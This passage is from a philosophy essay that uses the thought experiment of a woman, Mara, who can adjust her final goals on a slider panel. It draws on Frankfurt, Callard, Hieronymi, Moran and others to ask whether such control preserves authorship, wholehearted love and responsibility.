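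Better foresight would help. Mara could work through the different orders on paper before she touched the panel. If they all led to the same result, it would reflect her goals and not the order. If the results differed, she would know that her method didn't settle the matter. She could then keep both goals and put up with the conflict, or simply pick one. Picking wouldn't be a radical choice, since she would have a reason for either option, and she would know that she was picking. Twenty goals can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so she could try only a sample, but an augmented reasoner could try a great many. The danger is greatest for someone who can easily rewrite her goals but can't predict the results very far ahead.

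### Growing into a value

Judging each goal by the rest works well for removing goals and changing their strengths, but it's less clear how this could give someone a reason to acquire a value she doesn't yet understand. Agnes Callard addresses this problem in *Aspiration* (2018), partly in reply to Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, but if it doesn't, she seems to have had no reason to acquire it.

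Callard answers that a person can be guided by a value she only half grasps. In one of her examples, a student taking a music appreciation class can't yet hear what is good about the music, but she suspects that there is something to hear. She may need the promise of a good grade to keep her listening, but she doesn't think the grade is the point. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she will understand better later. As her understanding improves, she can see where her first idea of the music went wrong. On this view, the earlier self is trying to live up to a standard that the later self will grasp better, rather than designing the later self.

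Suppose Mara finds most contemporary music ugly but suspects that she is missing something. She could go to concerts for two years and learn to play some of the pieces. Or she could add a goal of playing contemporary music to the panel and set it to 8. She would then care about the music intensely but understand it no better, and she might care just as much about the bad pieces. But she could also set the goal to 3, so that she had the patience to sit through the concerts, and let her taste develop as she listened. Used this way, the panel would assist aspiration much as the grade does.

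A half-grasped value can also be an illusion. Someone drifting into a cult may feel she has glimpsed something important that she can't yet explain, and a few years later she may be sure she was right. Her later approval doesn't prove that she learned anything. Callard's account also doesn't meet Strawson's demand, because the student didn't choose to be the sort of person who would suspect the music was worth hearing. It does explain how she could gain a new value through her own efforts, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by wanting to shape their own lives.

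### Aims that come with being an agent

Perhaps the revising is done by an aim that isn't among the goals that can be revised. J. David Velleman proposed something like this in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). A person can step back from almost any of her motives and ask whether she should act on it. But in asking this she is already moved by a desire to act in accordance with reasons. She can't step back from that desire in the same way, because without it she would no longer be assessing anything. Velleman therefore thought that this desire could play the role of the agent herself. In later work he described the aim that all agents share as making sense of what they do.

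Christine Korsgaard argues for a more demanding version in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks that a person acts, rather than being moved by her impulses, only if she unifies herself under principles. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to taking the means to her ends and, Korsgaard argues, to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that she could will as universal laws. Klemick similarly thinks that people who wish to remake themselves usually want to get rid of whatever stops them from acting on good reasons, rather than to choose from nothing. They assume that those reasons would still apply to them afterwards. If some reasons bind every rational agent, then even someone who had given up most of her goals could still use those reasons to choose.

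This seems a good answer. As long as Mara is assessing her goals, she has at least the aim of getting the assessment right, and she can't keep assessing them if she gives up that aim. An agent has such aims just by being an agent, whereas the volitional necessities Frankfurt described differ from person to person.

But aims shared by every agent don't settle very much. Mara could act for reasons and make perfect sense of what she did whether she ended up valuing knowledge or friendship. The aim of making sense of herself might even give her a reason to delete one of these goals, because a person with fewer conflicts is easier to understand. Korsgaard's principles would rule out more, if her argument for them works. For example, they would rule out Mara giving herself the goal of cheating her pupils, though they wouldn't determine how much she should care about the cello. An agent with only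 these shared aims would have a starting point for revising its goals, but it would need more particular concerns before it could choose one life over another.

### The self as a group

Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, describes a circle similar to Strawson's regress, but he thinks there is a way out. He starts with the idea that a person's authentic self is the part of her that results from her authentically exercising control over what made her who she is. Her agency is authentic only if her actions express that self, so she needs an authentic self to have authentic agency, and vice versa.

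This is harmless for an adult who already has some of both. But babies have neither, and Mortimer argues that they couldn't acquire them even gradually, because the smallest step towards either requires some of the other. A child's inborn temperament doesn't solve the problem, because she didn't choose that either. An adult can also lose what she had. Mortimer describes Hana, whose husband and his family control her life for years. When she finally has a chance to leave, she finds her values are ones they gave her, and she feels she has nothing of her own to decide with.

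Mortimer takes it as given that some people have authentic selves, so he looks for the assumption that led to the paradox and concludes that it is the idea that a self consists of one individual. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, he proposes that other people are literally part of a person's self, and that the individual is like the head of an organisation, who makes the final decision after its departments have deliberated. On this view, a young child can act authentically from the start by relying on those who care for her, because they are part of her self. Hana can begin again by thinking through her options with a social worker who has become her friend.

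This would be useful advice for Mara. Her panel doesn't control what her friends think, so their views will stay the same when she moves her sliders. A friend could ask her why she was reviewing friendship first, and would probably notice quickly if she deleted it. But Mara would need to ask her friends before she moved any sliders, because afterwards she might not care what they thought.

Mortimer's account is less convincing as a solution to the paradox. He has to explain why Hana's friend is part of her self while her abusive family is not. He says the friend helps her regain control over her life, whereas the family undermines it. That distinction is sensible, but we could use it to separate good influences from bad ones without claiming that anyone is literally part of anyone else. The carers were also once children, so their selves need an explanation too. Mortimer can say that their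 selves were also partly made up of other people, and so on back through the generations, but then nobody in the chain chose its starting point.

A less drastic solution is to give up the assumption that only an authentic self can make an authentic choice. A child begins with preferences that she got from her parents and her temperament. She learns to question a few of them, then more, and gets better at it. She could gradually become the author of her goals, even though she wasn't at the beginning. Strawson would rightly point out that she still isn't ultimately responsible for how she turned out, but authorship in the ordinary sense may not require ultimate responsibility. On this view, the first entry in Mara's log could record her own choice, even though other people had chosen the sliders' starting positions.

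## Does a will need limits that it cannot remove?

Mara can make choices of her own even if she starts from settings that other people chose. Harry Frankfurt's later work raises the harder question of whether there must be some settings she cannot change. In 1971 he thought that a person's will is free when it is the will she wants. In two essays of the late 1980s, "Rationality and the Unthinkable" and "Concerning the Freedom and Limits of the Will", and again in lectures in 2004, he argued that someone who could have any will she liked would have no definite will at all. If he was right, the panel might leave Mara with less to govern herself by than she had before she bought it.

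### Frankfurt's later argument

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, starts from a puzzle about importance. Suppose Mara wants to know what she ought to care about. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and that difference must itself be important, since many differences are trivial. So to work out what is important, Mara must already be able to tell which differences are important. Frankfurt thinks she can escape this regress only by looking at what she actually cares about.

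So far this agrees with the earlier point that nobody can make a radical choice of all her values. Frankfurt adds that the cares she relies on must not be entirely up to her. Put in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A person directs herself by deciding what to do, and sometimes what to want, in the light of what she cares about.
2. Her cares can guide a decision only if they are facts she has to reckon with, and not something she settles in making it.
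3. If she could care about anything just by choosing to, her cares would be whatever she decided they were.
4. So a person whose will has no limits that she can't remove has nothing to direct herself by.

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt compared a will without limits to that of a character in a novel. The novelist can make the character brave or cowardly by writing it down, and there is no further fact for the novelist to get wrong. Real people can be wrong about themselves, as when they learn late that they love someone or find that they don't care about a career they trained for. In the lectures, Frankfurt calls the will "a thing as real as any reality outside us", and he thinks it can guide us only because it is independent of our wishes in this way.

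### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Frankfurt calls a limit of this kind a volitional necessity. A person cannot bring herself to will certain things, and she has no wish to overcome this limit. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but he says that we couldn't bring ourselves to act on it under any circumstances, and he calls such choices "unthinkable". Someone who calmly weighed the two and decided to spare the world would still have something wrong with him, because he had treated the choice as an open question.

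His other examples are less exotic. "Rationality and the Unthinkable" discusses American officers who received what they believed was a real order to launch nuclear missiles and refused to carry it out. Elsewhere he describes a mother who tries to give up her child for the child's own good and finds that she can't. Nothing physical stops the officers or the mother.

Some volitional necessities are common to nearly everyone. We can't make ourselves want injury, isolation or endless boredom for their own sake. Others come from what a particular person loves. Frankfurt defines love as an involuntary concern for something's good for its own sake, where no substitute would do. Mara can't help loving her brother, so she can't help counting his needs as reasons to act.

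An addict can't help wanting his drug either, but Frankfurt holds that compulsions and addictions force a person to do things against her will, whereas a lover's will fully supports her love. She may be unable to resist it, but she isn't trying to, and she doesn't want to be free of it at all. Cuypers, in *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), adds that being passive isn't the same as lacking voluntary control, since a person can be fully active in caring about something even though she can't start or stop caring at will.

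The willing addict from Frankfurt's early work is harder to classify, because he is also glad of what he can't resist. Frankfurt could answer that this man's craving would drive him to the drug whether he approved of it or not, while wholehearted love partly consists in endorsing it. But if the addict couldn't help approving either, the two cases would feel very similar from the inside. In "Volitional Necessities", Watson tried to separate the kinds of necessity involved here. According to Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, he ended up with three motivational structures.

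Frankfurt admits that he is simplifying. He says people are often so ambivalent that one can say only that part of them loves something and part of them doesn't. He therefore stipulates that the lovers he is discussing never waver. His argument is strongest for such people, who may be uncommon.

### What the panel changes

Before Mara had the panel, two things protected her concern for her brother. She couldn't have reduced it just by deciding to, and she couldn't have brought herself to try. The panel removes only the first. She can now set the slider to 0 if she chooses, but she may still be unable to bring herself to do it.

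Frankfurt himself accepts that there may be steps that would make a person's love fade, but he says a wholehearted lover can't bring himself to take them. Mara could always have made her love for her brother fade by no longer answering his calls, moving abroad and dwelling on his faults, yet she would never have done so. The panel only gives her a faster way to do it, and if doing it was unthinkable before, the added speed needn't make it thinkable.

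The panel might even help Mara go on caring. On Frankfurt's account, caring about something involves more than wanting it. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the wish disappears, but a person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. If Mara was tired one winter and noticed that her brother's slider had slipped to 7, she would probably push it back up. This would be goal preservation, which means acting to keep one's present final goals in force.

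Frankfurt could object that love is involuntary by definition, so if Mara can end her concern for her brother at will, it isn't love, however unwilling she is to end it. But then her love would stop when the courier delivered the panel, before she had opened the box and without any change in how she felt or behaved, which would be very odd. We do better to drop the requirement that she be unable to end her concern at will and keep the part of the definition about what she can bring herself to do.

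He would have a reason to resist, because the second step of his argument requires her cares to be facts she has to reckon with. But they are still such facts when Mara stands at the panel, since the slider is at 9 whether she likes it or not. The number can surprise her, and until she moves the slider, her concern influences every decision she makes, including whether to move it. Cuypers points out that Frankfurt's necessities can hold at one time and lapse later. Frankfurt also says that love comes and goes within a single life, though not at will. So whatever guides a decision has to stay fixed while she makes it, but it needn't be permanent.

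Cuypers would probably doubt that a panel like Mara's could exist. He thinks caring about something will always be what Jon Elster called a by-product, a state that people can't bring about intelligently and intentionally. This doubt is about whether the sliders control caring, so it doesn't show that caring would lose its authority if they did.

Given the could/would distinction, Frankfurt's argument shows at most that a person needs some goals she can't bring herself to change. It gives us no reason to think that she needs goals she lacks the means to change. Even the weaker conclusion seems too strong. Another panel owner, Ivo, might regard every setting as negotiable. If someone offers him a thousand pounds to set his concern for his daughter to 0, he considers it, then refuses because his concern for her is at 9 and his interest in money is at 3. Ivo may not love his daughter the way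 most parents love their children, and Frankfurt would say that something is wrong with him. But Ivo knows what he wants, has a reason for refusing and acts on it, so he has enough to direct himself by.

If all of Ivo's goals were at 1, or if he had no more reason to keep any setting than to change it, Frankfurt would be right that he had no basis for choosing. But the problem would be that he lacked settled goals, and he could have those without finding anything unthinkable.

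### People who are not wholehearted

The panel is more dangerous for ordinary, ambivalent people. Suppose Mara's brother has been ill for years. She loves him, but at three in the morning part of her would like to stop worrying about him. Without the panel, this wish does little harm, because her mood passes before she could act on it. The panel removes a technical obstacle that helps keep people who waver from giving up what they care about, as volitional necessity does for Frankfurt's lovers.

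Mara could also lose the care little by little. Suppose she could not bear to make a drastic cut, but could tolerate lowering the slider by a tenth of its current value on a bad night. Twenty-one bad nights would take it from 9 to below 1. Each cut would make the next one easier, because she would object to it less. A wholehearted lover wouldn't make the first cut, but Mara might, and she might never face a choice that seemed unthinkable to her.

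John Davenport's *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, a reply to Frankfurt, distinguishes a weaker kind of volitional necessity, which a person can try to oppose, from a stronger kind, which she can't. Someone bound by the stronger kind can't act in order to weaken her care, or pursue anything, such as an experiment or a line of questioning, that she knows puts it at risk. But she can do something that she expects to weaken it as a side effect.

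If Mara's concern for her brother were a necessity of the stronger kind, she couldn't set it to 3, or even lower it for a month to see how that felt. She could still take a job abroad, knowing that they would drift apart. She could also use the panel to get a similar result more quickly, by raising the cello to 10 and leaving her brother at 9. She might tell herself that she had done nothing to him, but from then on her practice would usually come first.

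The mother who can't give up her child is an example of the weaker kind, as Davenport observes, because she does try. The panel would appeal most to someone like her. She could lower her love for the child and then hand the child over, as she thinks best. By Frankfurt's 1971 theory this would seem to free her, since her love is stopping her from doing what she wants. Cuypers, explaining the later view, says that escaping what one cares about is inevitably a betrayal of oneself. Neither description seems quite right, because she would be acting on her judgement about the child's good, which presumably came from the same love she was about to reduce. She would have less to regret if she could give up the child without lowering her love, but she has already found that she can't.

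### Could norms do the work instead?

Davenport mainly replies that reasons can give a person the guidance Frankfurt expects from necessities. He thinks people can recognise values and norms and form new cares in response, even if those values don't connect with anything they already want. He calls this "projective motivation" and finds versions of it in Kant and Kierkegaard.

Suppose Mara learns that prisoners in her town have no access to music. None of her goals concerns prisoners. She comes to think that teaching them music would be worthwhile, starts doing it, and over the next year begins to care about it a great deal. Frankfurt would look for an older care that explains the new one, such as her interest in teaching or her dislike of waste. Davenport would say she didn't need one, because seeing that the work was worth doing was enough. If he is right, a person could revise any of her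 cares without doing so arbitrarily.

Danaher gives a related answer to Owens's claim that a person who can change everything has nothing fixed left to base decisions on. He thinks the claim assumes that things are valuable only because someone desires them. On that assumption, a person with an innate desire to murder would have a standard to live by, and meeting it would make their life meaningful. Danaher finds this absurd. If some moral standards don't depend on our desires, they still apply to someone who can change all her desires.

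Frankfurt rejects this because he thinks that nothing is important in itself. But he also has an objection that doesn't depend on that view. People reasonably take no interest in many things they recognise as valuable, because those things don't fit into their lives. Mara can see the value of astronomy, nursing and restoring old boats. Norms might forbid her to set her concern for her brother to 0, but they won't settle whether she should spend her life on the cello or on boats.

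This is a fair point about how much norms can settle, but it doesn't show that a will needs necessities after all. Mara can choose the cello for good reasons even if she could have chosen boats for equally good ones. If she also wants the choice to express who she is, her existing love of music will favour the cello, even if she could give up that love. But Davenport's reply fits some uses of the panel better than others. He describes projective motivation as a process, distinct from an instant decision, in which motivation grows in response to what seems to justify it. If Mara set "teaching prisoners" to 8 on the evening she first read about them, she would have the motivation without having gone through that process.

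Watson's essay suggests a different problem for Frankfurt. According to Davenport, Watson separates caring about something from identifying with it, and thinks that a person's cares can conflict in a way that her identifications can't. Davenport disagrees, because Frankfurt himself discusses people who identify with conflicting things. But if Watson is right, someone might be unable to stop caring about something she doesn't identify with. Mara may have been like this about her colleagues' admiration before she had the panel. Being unable to stop wanting it didn't make the wish any more hers. If a care is hers because she identifies with it, her inability to give it up doesn't seem to make it much more so.

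Davenport also imagines a wilful wanton, whose only firm commitment is to avoid being defined by any other commitment. Such a person might set all her sliders at random each morning and be unable to bring herself to stop. She would have a limit that she couldn't remove, but it would give her almost nothing to live by. So such a limit isn't enough to give someone a definite character, and Ivo suggests that it isn't needed either.

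The examples may also be weaker than they look. Davenport suggests that the missile officers may simply have found launching much harder than they expected, especially as they couldn't be certain the country was under attack. An observer would have trouble telling this difficulty from real impossibility, and the officers might too. People often say "I couldn't" when they mean it would have been far too hard. That difficulty is enough to explain why the officers were steady, and a person with a panel could be steady for the same reason.

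### The hyperagency objection

Frankfurt's argument concerns what a will needs in order to be a will. Some writers on human enhancement also think that people need limits, but mostly for other reasons. They include Michael Sandel, in "The Case Against Perfection" (2004); Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it published *Beyond Therapy* (2003); and Michael Hauskeller, who later refined Sandel's position. They object to hyperagency, which goes well beyond Mara's panel.

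Danaher gives the objections a common form. The first premise is that the enhancement project will lead people to believe in hyperagency, pursue it or attain it. The second is that this will have certain bad consequences, and the third is that we should stop or rethink anything that has those consequences. The conclusion is that we should stop or rethink enhancement. The objections differ mainly in which bad consequences they involve. Only Owens's claim that decisions need fixed points clearly concerns agency. The others concern how good a hyperagent's life would be, or how people would treat one another in a society of hyperagents.

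Danaher also questions the other steps. He argues that some of the objections apply only once people have attained hyperagency, which nobody has yet. He also takes the broadly liberal view that the state has no authority to ban a technology on the grounds that some users might find their lives less meaningful, especially when the harm is private. Someone could accept that view and still advise Mara not to buy a panel.

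### Losing what is given

Sandel fears that people who can design themselves will stop seeing their talents as gifts. Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, presents the argument in two steps. People who recognise that they have received something unearned feel grateful, and gratitude leads them to help others without expecting a return. Danaher gives the example of a healthy man with a rare blood type who feels lucky and so donates blood. If people thought they controlled their own fortunes, they might decide that anyone worse off hadn't tried hard enough.

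Danaher replies to each link. People can be grateful without having received a gift, as when a collector is grateful to a dealer who sells him a rare book at full price. They can also help one another out of empathy, sympathy or trust, so losing some gratitude needn't end solidarity. He adds that people can cultivate gratitude, for example by keeping a diary of things they are thankful for, and that enhancement might help. He answers the worry that gratitude produced on purpose would be inauthentic by arguing that someone may sincerely want to be more grateful and need help to overcome the biases that prevent it.

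According to More, Sandel's argument must rest on religion because there can be no gifts without a giver. That conclusion is hasty, since people without religion often feel thankful for good luck. More's other point, that nobody is entirely self-made, is better. Even with the panel, Mara won't have chosen her ear for pitch, her parents or her brother.

The argument, sound or not, is about relations between people. Mara might become a smug neighbour after years at the panel and still be fully the author of her smugness.

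### Losing meaning

Hauskeller thinks that the pursuit of hyperagency makes people dissatisfied with the good things they already have. If they expect ever greater pleasures from enhancement, what they have now will seem poor by comparison, and when the greater pleasures arrive, they will expect greater ones still. One of his targets is Bostrom, who imagines future music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak.

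Danaher answers that people can value improving themselves for its own sake, though he admits that this wouldn't restore the other things Hauskeller fears losing. He relies more on Frances Kamm's point that people can make small improvements for particular reasons without any drive to master everything. Hauskeller replies that individual motives don't matter, because his concern is with a habit of mind in the whole culture. But Danaher points out that dissatisfaction has to be somebody's dissatisfaction, so Hauskeller can't leave individuals out. Danaher concedes that both sides are guessing about psychology.

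Saskia Nagel offers some evidence for a related worry, that too many options would leave people confused and full of regret. She cites consumer-choice research suggesting that people with more options are sometimes less happy with their choices. Danaher cites a review of 50 such studies that found almost no effect on average, although the results varied more than chance would explain. Other research indicates that people most regret large decisions they can't reverse, whereas Mara can reverse hers as long as she still wants to.

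Danaher also adapts an argument from Thomas Nagel, who thought that life is absurd because we take our projects seriously but can always step back and doubt them. Most people avoid doing this often, but Mara's panel would remind her every day that what she lives for is set to 9 and could be set to 3. Danaher thinks that some things would still be hard to doubt, such as the badness of torturing a child for fun, and that people absorbed in a project may never consider changing it. If the reminders did discourage Mara, she might act less, but this would be an effect on her morale and would differ from person to person.

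According to More, Kass's main fear is almost the opposite of Sandel's. Sandel thinks enhancement would open up too much, while Kass thinks it would narrow and flatten human life. Mara could use the panel to lower each goal that caused her trouble until she had a calm life with very little in it. We might pity her, but if she knew what she was giving up and had reasons for it, our objection would be to what she chose.

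Control could also make a life more meaningful. Danaher discusses Aaron Smuts's view that a life has meaning in proportion to the good it causes. Weakness of will and conflicting desires often prevent people from doing good, and hyperagents could remove these obstacles. He rejects the complaint that this would make good deeds too easy, arguing that Bill Gates's charity wouldn't be more meaningful if Gates first lost his fortune and earned it again.

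### Too much responsibility

Sandel also predicts that responsibility will expand enormously. People now attribute much of what they are to chance, and he considers this a blessing because they don't have to answer for all of it. In Saskia Nagel's example, nobody blames a worker who tries hard but loses concentration under great stress. If she could have taken modafinil, a drug that helps people stay alert, others might blame her for not taking it.

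Danaher explains how this could happen. We blame a drunk driver for losing control of his car because he had control earlier, when he decided to drink or to drive. Courts sometimes reason similarly about a diabetic who causes an accident after failing to manage his condition. Every enhancement a person could have used adds another earlier moment when she had control. If Mara snaps at a pupil because she feels unappreciated, she can no longer excuse herself by saying that she has always needed praise, since she could have lowered the slider that morning.

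He takes the worry seriously, mainly because the burden might be unfair. Pilots and surgeons put other people at risk more often than cellists do, so they would face more pressure to enhance themselves. He suggests that institutions could share the burden on pilots by supplying the drugs and reminding pilots to take them. The charge about well-being that Gordon examines depends on how heavy the new duties would be. More largely accepts that they would be heavy but thinks they are worth it, because progress always means taking on more responsibility.

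This objection doesn't fit well with the claim that the panel undermines authorship. People could fairly blame Mara for leaving her wish for admiration at 7 only if that was her own choice. Someone who thinks no choice at the panel is hers therefore has a reason to excuse her. Sandel's prediction might still come true, because people often blame one another unfairly. But if the blame would be fair, Mara has gained control she can fairly be held responsible for.

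## Is adjusting a goal the same as making up one's mind about it?

If Mara snaps at a pupil because she left her wish for admiration at 7, people can blame her for failing to manage her own mind, much as they might blame her for neglecting the brakes on her car. They can also blame her for what she thinks worthwhile, because she acted as though praise mattered more than a child's feelings. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has argued that managing oneself and judging what is worthwhile involve different kinds of control. If she is right, moving a slider is no substitute for deciding that something is worth pursuing.

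### Settling a question and taking a pill

The distinction is easiest to see with belief. Suppose Mara thinks the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes, then learns that she has to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. In reaching that conclusion she already believes it, and she doesn't have to do anything more. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, calls this evaluative control, in which we control an attitude by settling the question it answers. Managerial control is the kind we have over a coffee cup when we decide where it should be and put it there. We can have this kind of control over beliefs too. Philosophers have imagined a pill that makes people believe something and forget that they took the pill. If Mara took one to believe that the drive was short, because she was tired of worrying about it, she would be exercising managerial control over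 her belief.

The two kinds of control respond to different reasons. Suppose Mara's life depends on testifying convincingly that a butler is innocent, and she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to have the belief that he is innocent, but that reason has no bearing on whether he is. Hieronymi calls this an extrinsic reason. If Mara finds the reason convincing, she will believe only that it would be good to believe him innocent.

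Managing a belief needn't involve deceiving oneself. In another of Hieronymi's examples, someone can't sleep because her friends are driving home through a storm. She phones them so that she can sleep, but her reason for believing they are safe is that they answer.

Hieronymi argues that taking a pill to change a belief would differ from changing one's mind even if the method were less roundabout. Cooking dinner takes many steps, but it is as voluntary as raising an arm. If someone could produce dinner just by deciding to, she would be doing the same thing more easily. In the same way, a faster route from wanting a belief to having it is still a way of managing the belief. So the panel's speed doesn't turn moving a slider into making up one's mind.

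Suppose that after a dull year, Mara's slider for the cello has slipped to 4. A friend could play her an old recording and remind her what a good performance can do, and she might conclude that music is worth pursuing after all. Or she could turn the slider back up to 8.

Adjusting a goal is only partly like forming a belief. If Mara concludes that the drive will take longer, she thereby believes it, and if she decides to practise tonight, she thereby intends to. But she could conclude that music deserved an 8 and find that the slider had only risen to 5. As Watson pointed out, what a person values and what moves her can differ.

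### Why management cannot come first

Hieronymi argues in *Reflection and Responsibility* (2013) that a common explanation of responsibility is backwards. According to that explanation, humans are responsible for themselves, and animals aren't, because humans can reflect on their own minds and change them.

The idea is tempting because of how people control their actions. When Mara cooks supper, she has in mind what she is going to do, and she can do it for any reason she finds good enough, such as being hungry or wanting to win a bet. Hieronymi calls these two features awareness and discretion. One might naturally suppose that Mara is responsible for her goals if she controls them in the same way, by reviewing them, deciding how they should be and changing them to match. The panel would then be an almost perfect tool for becoming responsible for oneself.

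But looking over her goals doesn't give Mara any control unless she can also change them, and she changes them by moving a slider, which is an intentional action. We can't explain why people are responsible for their intentional actions by pointing to another intentional action. We would then have to explain why Mara is responsible for moving the slider, and a further action directed at herself would raise the same question. Galen Strawson concluded from a similar regress that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Hieronymi concludes instead that responsibility must have a more basic source than control over oneself.

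Elizabeth Anscombe observed that when people do something intentionally, we can ask them for their reasons. "No particular reason" is a good answer, just as "none" is a good answer when someone is asked how much money is in their pocket. The question about reasons doesn't apply if the person didn't know they were doing the thing, just as the question about money doesn't apply if they have no pocket. Hieronymi explains this by saying that anyone who acts intentionally has settled for themselves the question of whether to do so. Their answer to that question reveals something about what they take to be true or worthwhile, which is what others react to when they resent or admire them.

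People can also be responsible for things that don't express their answer to any question. If Mara's dog bites the postman, she may be to blame because the dog is hers to control, but nobody can ask for her reasons for the bite. Hieronymi says that the dog's behaviour falls within Mara's jurisdiction. One attitude can involve both kinds of responsibility. Suppose a member of a prize committee is meant to judge without knowing the candidates' names, but she stays for a conversation and learns that candidate four is Jones. We can ask what evidence she has for that belief and also blame her for staying in the room.

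The panel gives Mara much more control over her goals, but this control resembles the control she would gain over her dog by training it. Having more control doesn't by itself make her goals better reflect what she thinks is worthwhile.

Hieronymi's argument is about responsibility, and a person can be responsible for a goal she has never examined. Hieronymi allows that reflection matters for authenticity, which requires people to step back and re-evaluate the assumptions that shaped them. Someone who becomes more authentic is, she says, "more truly her own self". Mara could gain this kind of authorship at the panel, but she would do so by asking whether her goals were worth having, which she could also do without sliders.

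### A reward for wanting something

In "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983), Gregory Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get the money tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner detects that at midnight tonight you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won or lost the million, so drinking will only make you ill. If you realize this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

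The million dollars is the wrong kind of reason. It is a reason to have the intention, but you form an intention by settling whether to act, and the money doesn't seem to give you any reason to drink. Hieronymi gives a more ordinary example. A man doesn't want to marry his partner, who is unhappy about this but cares much more about his state of mind than about a wedding. He would gladly intend to marry if he never had to do it, but he can't form the intention on that condition.

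Sometimes a reason for having an intention is also a reason for acting. If a boss cares only that her employee is willing to finish a job today, the employee can decide to finish it in order to have the intention that will please her. Niko Kolodny has suggested that nobody may ever have sufficient reason to intend something without sufficient reason to do it, since intentions tend to lead to actions. Hieronymi replies that someone might still mistakenly think he had sufficient reason only to intend it, and that he could not then form the intention.

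Suppose the billionaire offers Mara a million dollars if, at midnight, she cares about stamps for their own sake. Thinking about the money won't make her care, because it doesn't make stamps seem any more worth caring about. But with the panel she can add stamps as a goal, set it to 6 and collect the money. She can therefore change her final goals for reasons that couldn't have changed them directly.

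On Hieronymi's view, Mara still wouldn't have made up her mind about stamps, because setting the slider would show what she thought of a million dollars rather than what she thought of stamps. If she could find things important for any reason she liked, doing so would no longer express a view about them. The thousand pounds Ivo was offered to stop caring about his daughter was also the wrong kind of reason, because it gave him reason to move the slider but not to think she mattered less.

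By the next morning, though, Mara might be studying an old engraving and able to explain what makes it fine. Hieronymi says that if a pill really gave someone a belief, that person would be open to all the usual questions and criticisms about it. Mara should likewise have to answer for her interest in stamps, even though she acquired it for the money. If she wanted stamps but could see nothing in them, her new goal would be more like a craving. So the way she acquired the goal doesn't settle how she will relate to it afterwards.

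### Deciding what one thinks and finding it out

Richard Moran draws a related contrast in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Mara whether she thinks it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind. She learns what she thinks by deciding what to think. But people can also find out about their attitudes as an observer would. Moran describes a patient whose analyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers whether that person really did betray her, she may not think so, which leaves her knowing that she has the feeling without being able to endorse it.

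Mara might come to know her own goals only in this way. When her brother rings late at night, she could look at the slider to predict whether she will answer, instead of thinking about whether he needs her. Moran discusses Sartre's similar example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and later wonders whether his resolution is strong enough to keep him from gambling. The gambler treats his resolution as a force acting on him, even though it is still up to him whether he gambles.

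Moran thinks that when reasoning works properly, it ends in a belief or intention. On his view, reasoning has failed if it ends only in the thought that some belief would be best, and the person must then find a way to acquire that belief. In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler quotes Moran's remark that "having lost authority, I could only fall back on control".

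Someone who only managed herself would be odd. Suppose Mara kept her pupils at 8 because fond teachers keep their jobs, and her brother at 9 because people with close families live longer. She might treat them all very well, but if we asked why her brother mattered, she would tell us the advantages of caring about him rather than anything about him. This is the alienation that worries Moran. The panel makes it easier to live like this, but Mara can still think about her brother when she decides where to set his slider.

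### What reflection might still contribute

Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, tries to restore reflection's role in responsibility without falling into the regress. She thinks we are responsible in the basic sense for attitudes over which we have "direct deliberative leverage", if we can also know about them. We have such leverage over an attitude if it is a kind that deliberation can normally produce without an intermediate action or attitude. For example, a small child at the top of the stairs might imagine falling, not want to fall, and so decide to stay where she is. She needn't think about her own mind, or do anything to herself, to form the intention.

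Young children have this leverage, but we don't hold them responsible as we do adults. Malmgren argues that this is because blameless ignorance excuses people. Someone who treads on a ladybird she couldn't have seen isn't to blame for killing it. If no human could detect ladybirds, a rule against treading on them wouldn't even apply to us. Similarly, she argues that rules about what to believe or intend, and for what reasons, apply only to people who can usually tell what they believe and intend, and why.

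So for Malmgren, people need reflection to know their attitudes rather than to control them. This is consistent with Hieronymi's view of a man who has always lived among chauvinists and couldn't have done better by trying harder. She thinks women can still rightly resent his disrespect. Malmgren can agree, because the man may know perfectly well what he thinks of women.

If we extend Malmgren's account to goals, the panel's display could add more to Mara's responsibility for her goals than its sliders do. She used to underestimate how much she wanted admiration, but after reading the 7 she can no longer plead ignorance. The sliders give her no extra control through deliberation, because moving one is a separate action from deliberating. Malmgren also suggests that attitudes that only surgery or drugs could alter would arguably not be beliefs or intentions. If Mara's goals stopped responding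 to her thinking and changed only when she moved the sliders, she would have lost something important. But a panel with sliders need not work this way, and it would be odd to design one that did.

Extending the account this far is harder than it looks, because Malmgren is writing about beliefs and intentions, and she doesn't think we can directly influence urges or deep-seated feelings. Mara's final goals seem to be partly judgements and partly wants. If wants don't respond to reasons, managing them may be the best she can do.

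### Can a desire have reasons of its own?

In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Tooming argues that desires do respond to reasons, including desires for things for their own sake. He distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it. Someone who wants an ice cream and gets it has satisfied her desire, but the ice cream may still disappoint her. On his view, a reason for desiring something is a fact that explains why getting it would satisfy the person.

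Desires seem to follow such reasons fairly well. They usually weaken when getting what we want keeps disappointing us, and strengthen when it turns out better than we expected. Imagination can have a similar effect. Tooming cites experiments in which people who vividly imagined helping someone became more willing to help, and others in which food cravings grew or shrank depending on how appealing people imagined eating to be. The response isn't perfectly reliable, since people are often wrong about what will satisfy them and some desires survive any amount of disappointment.

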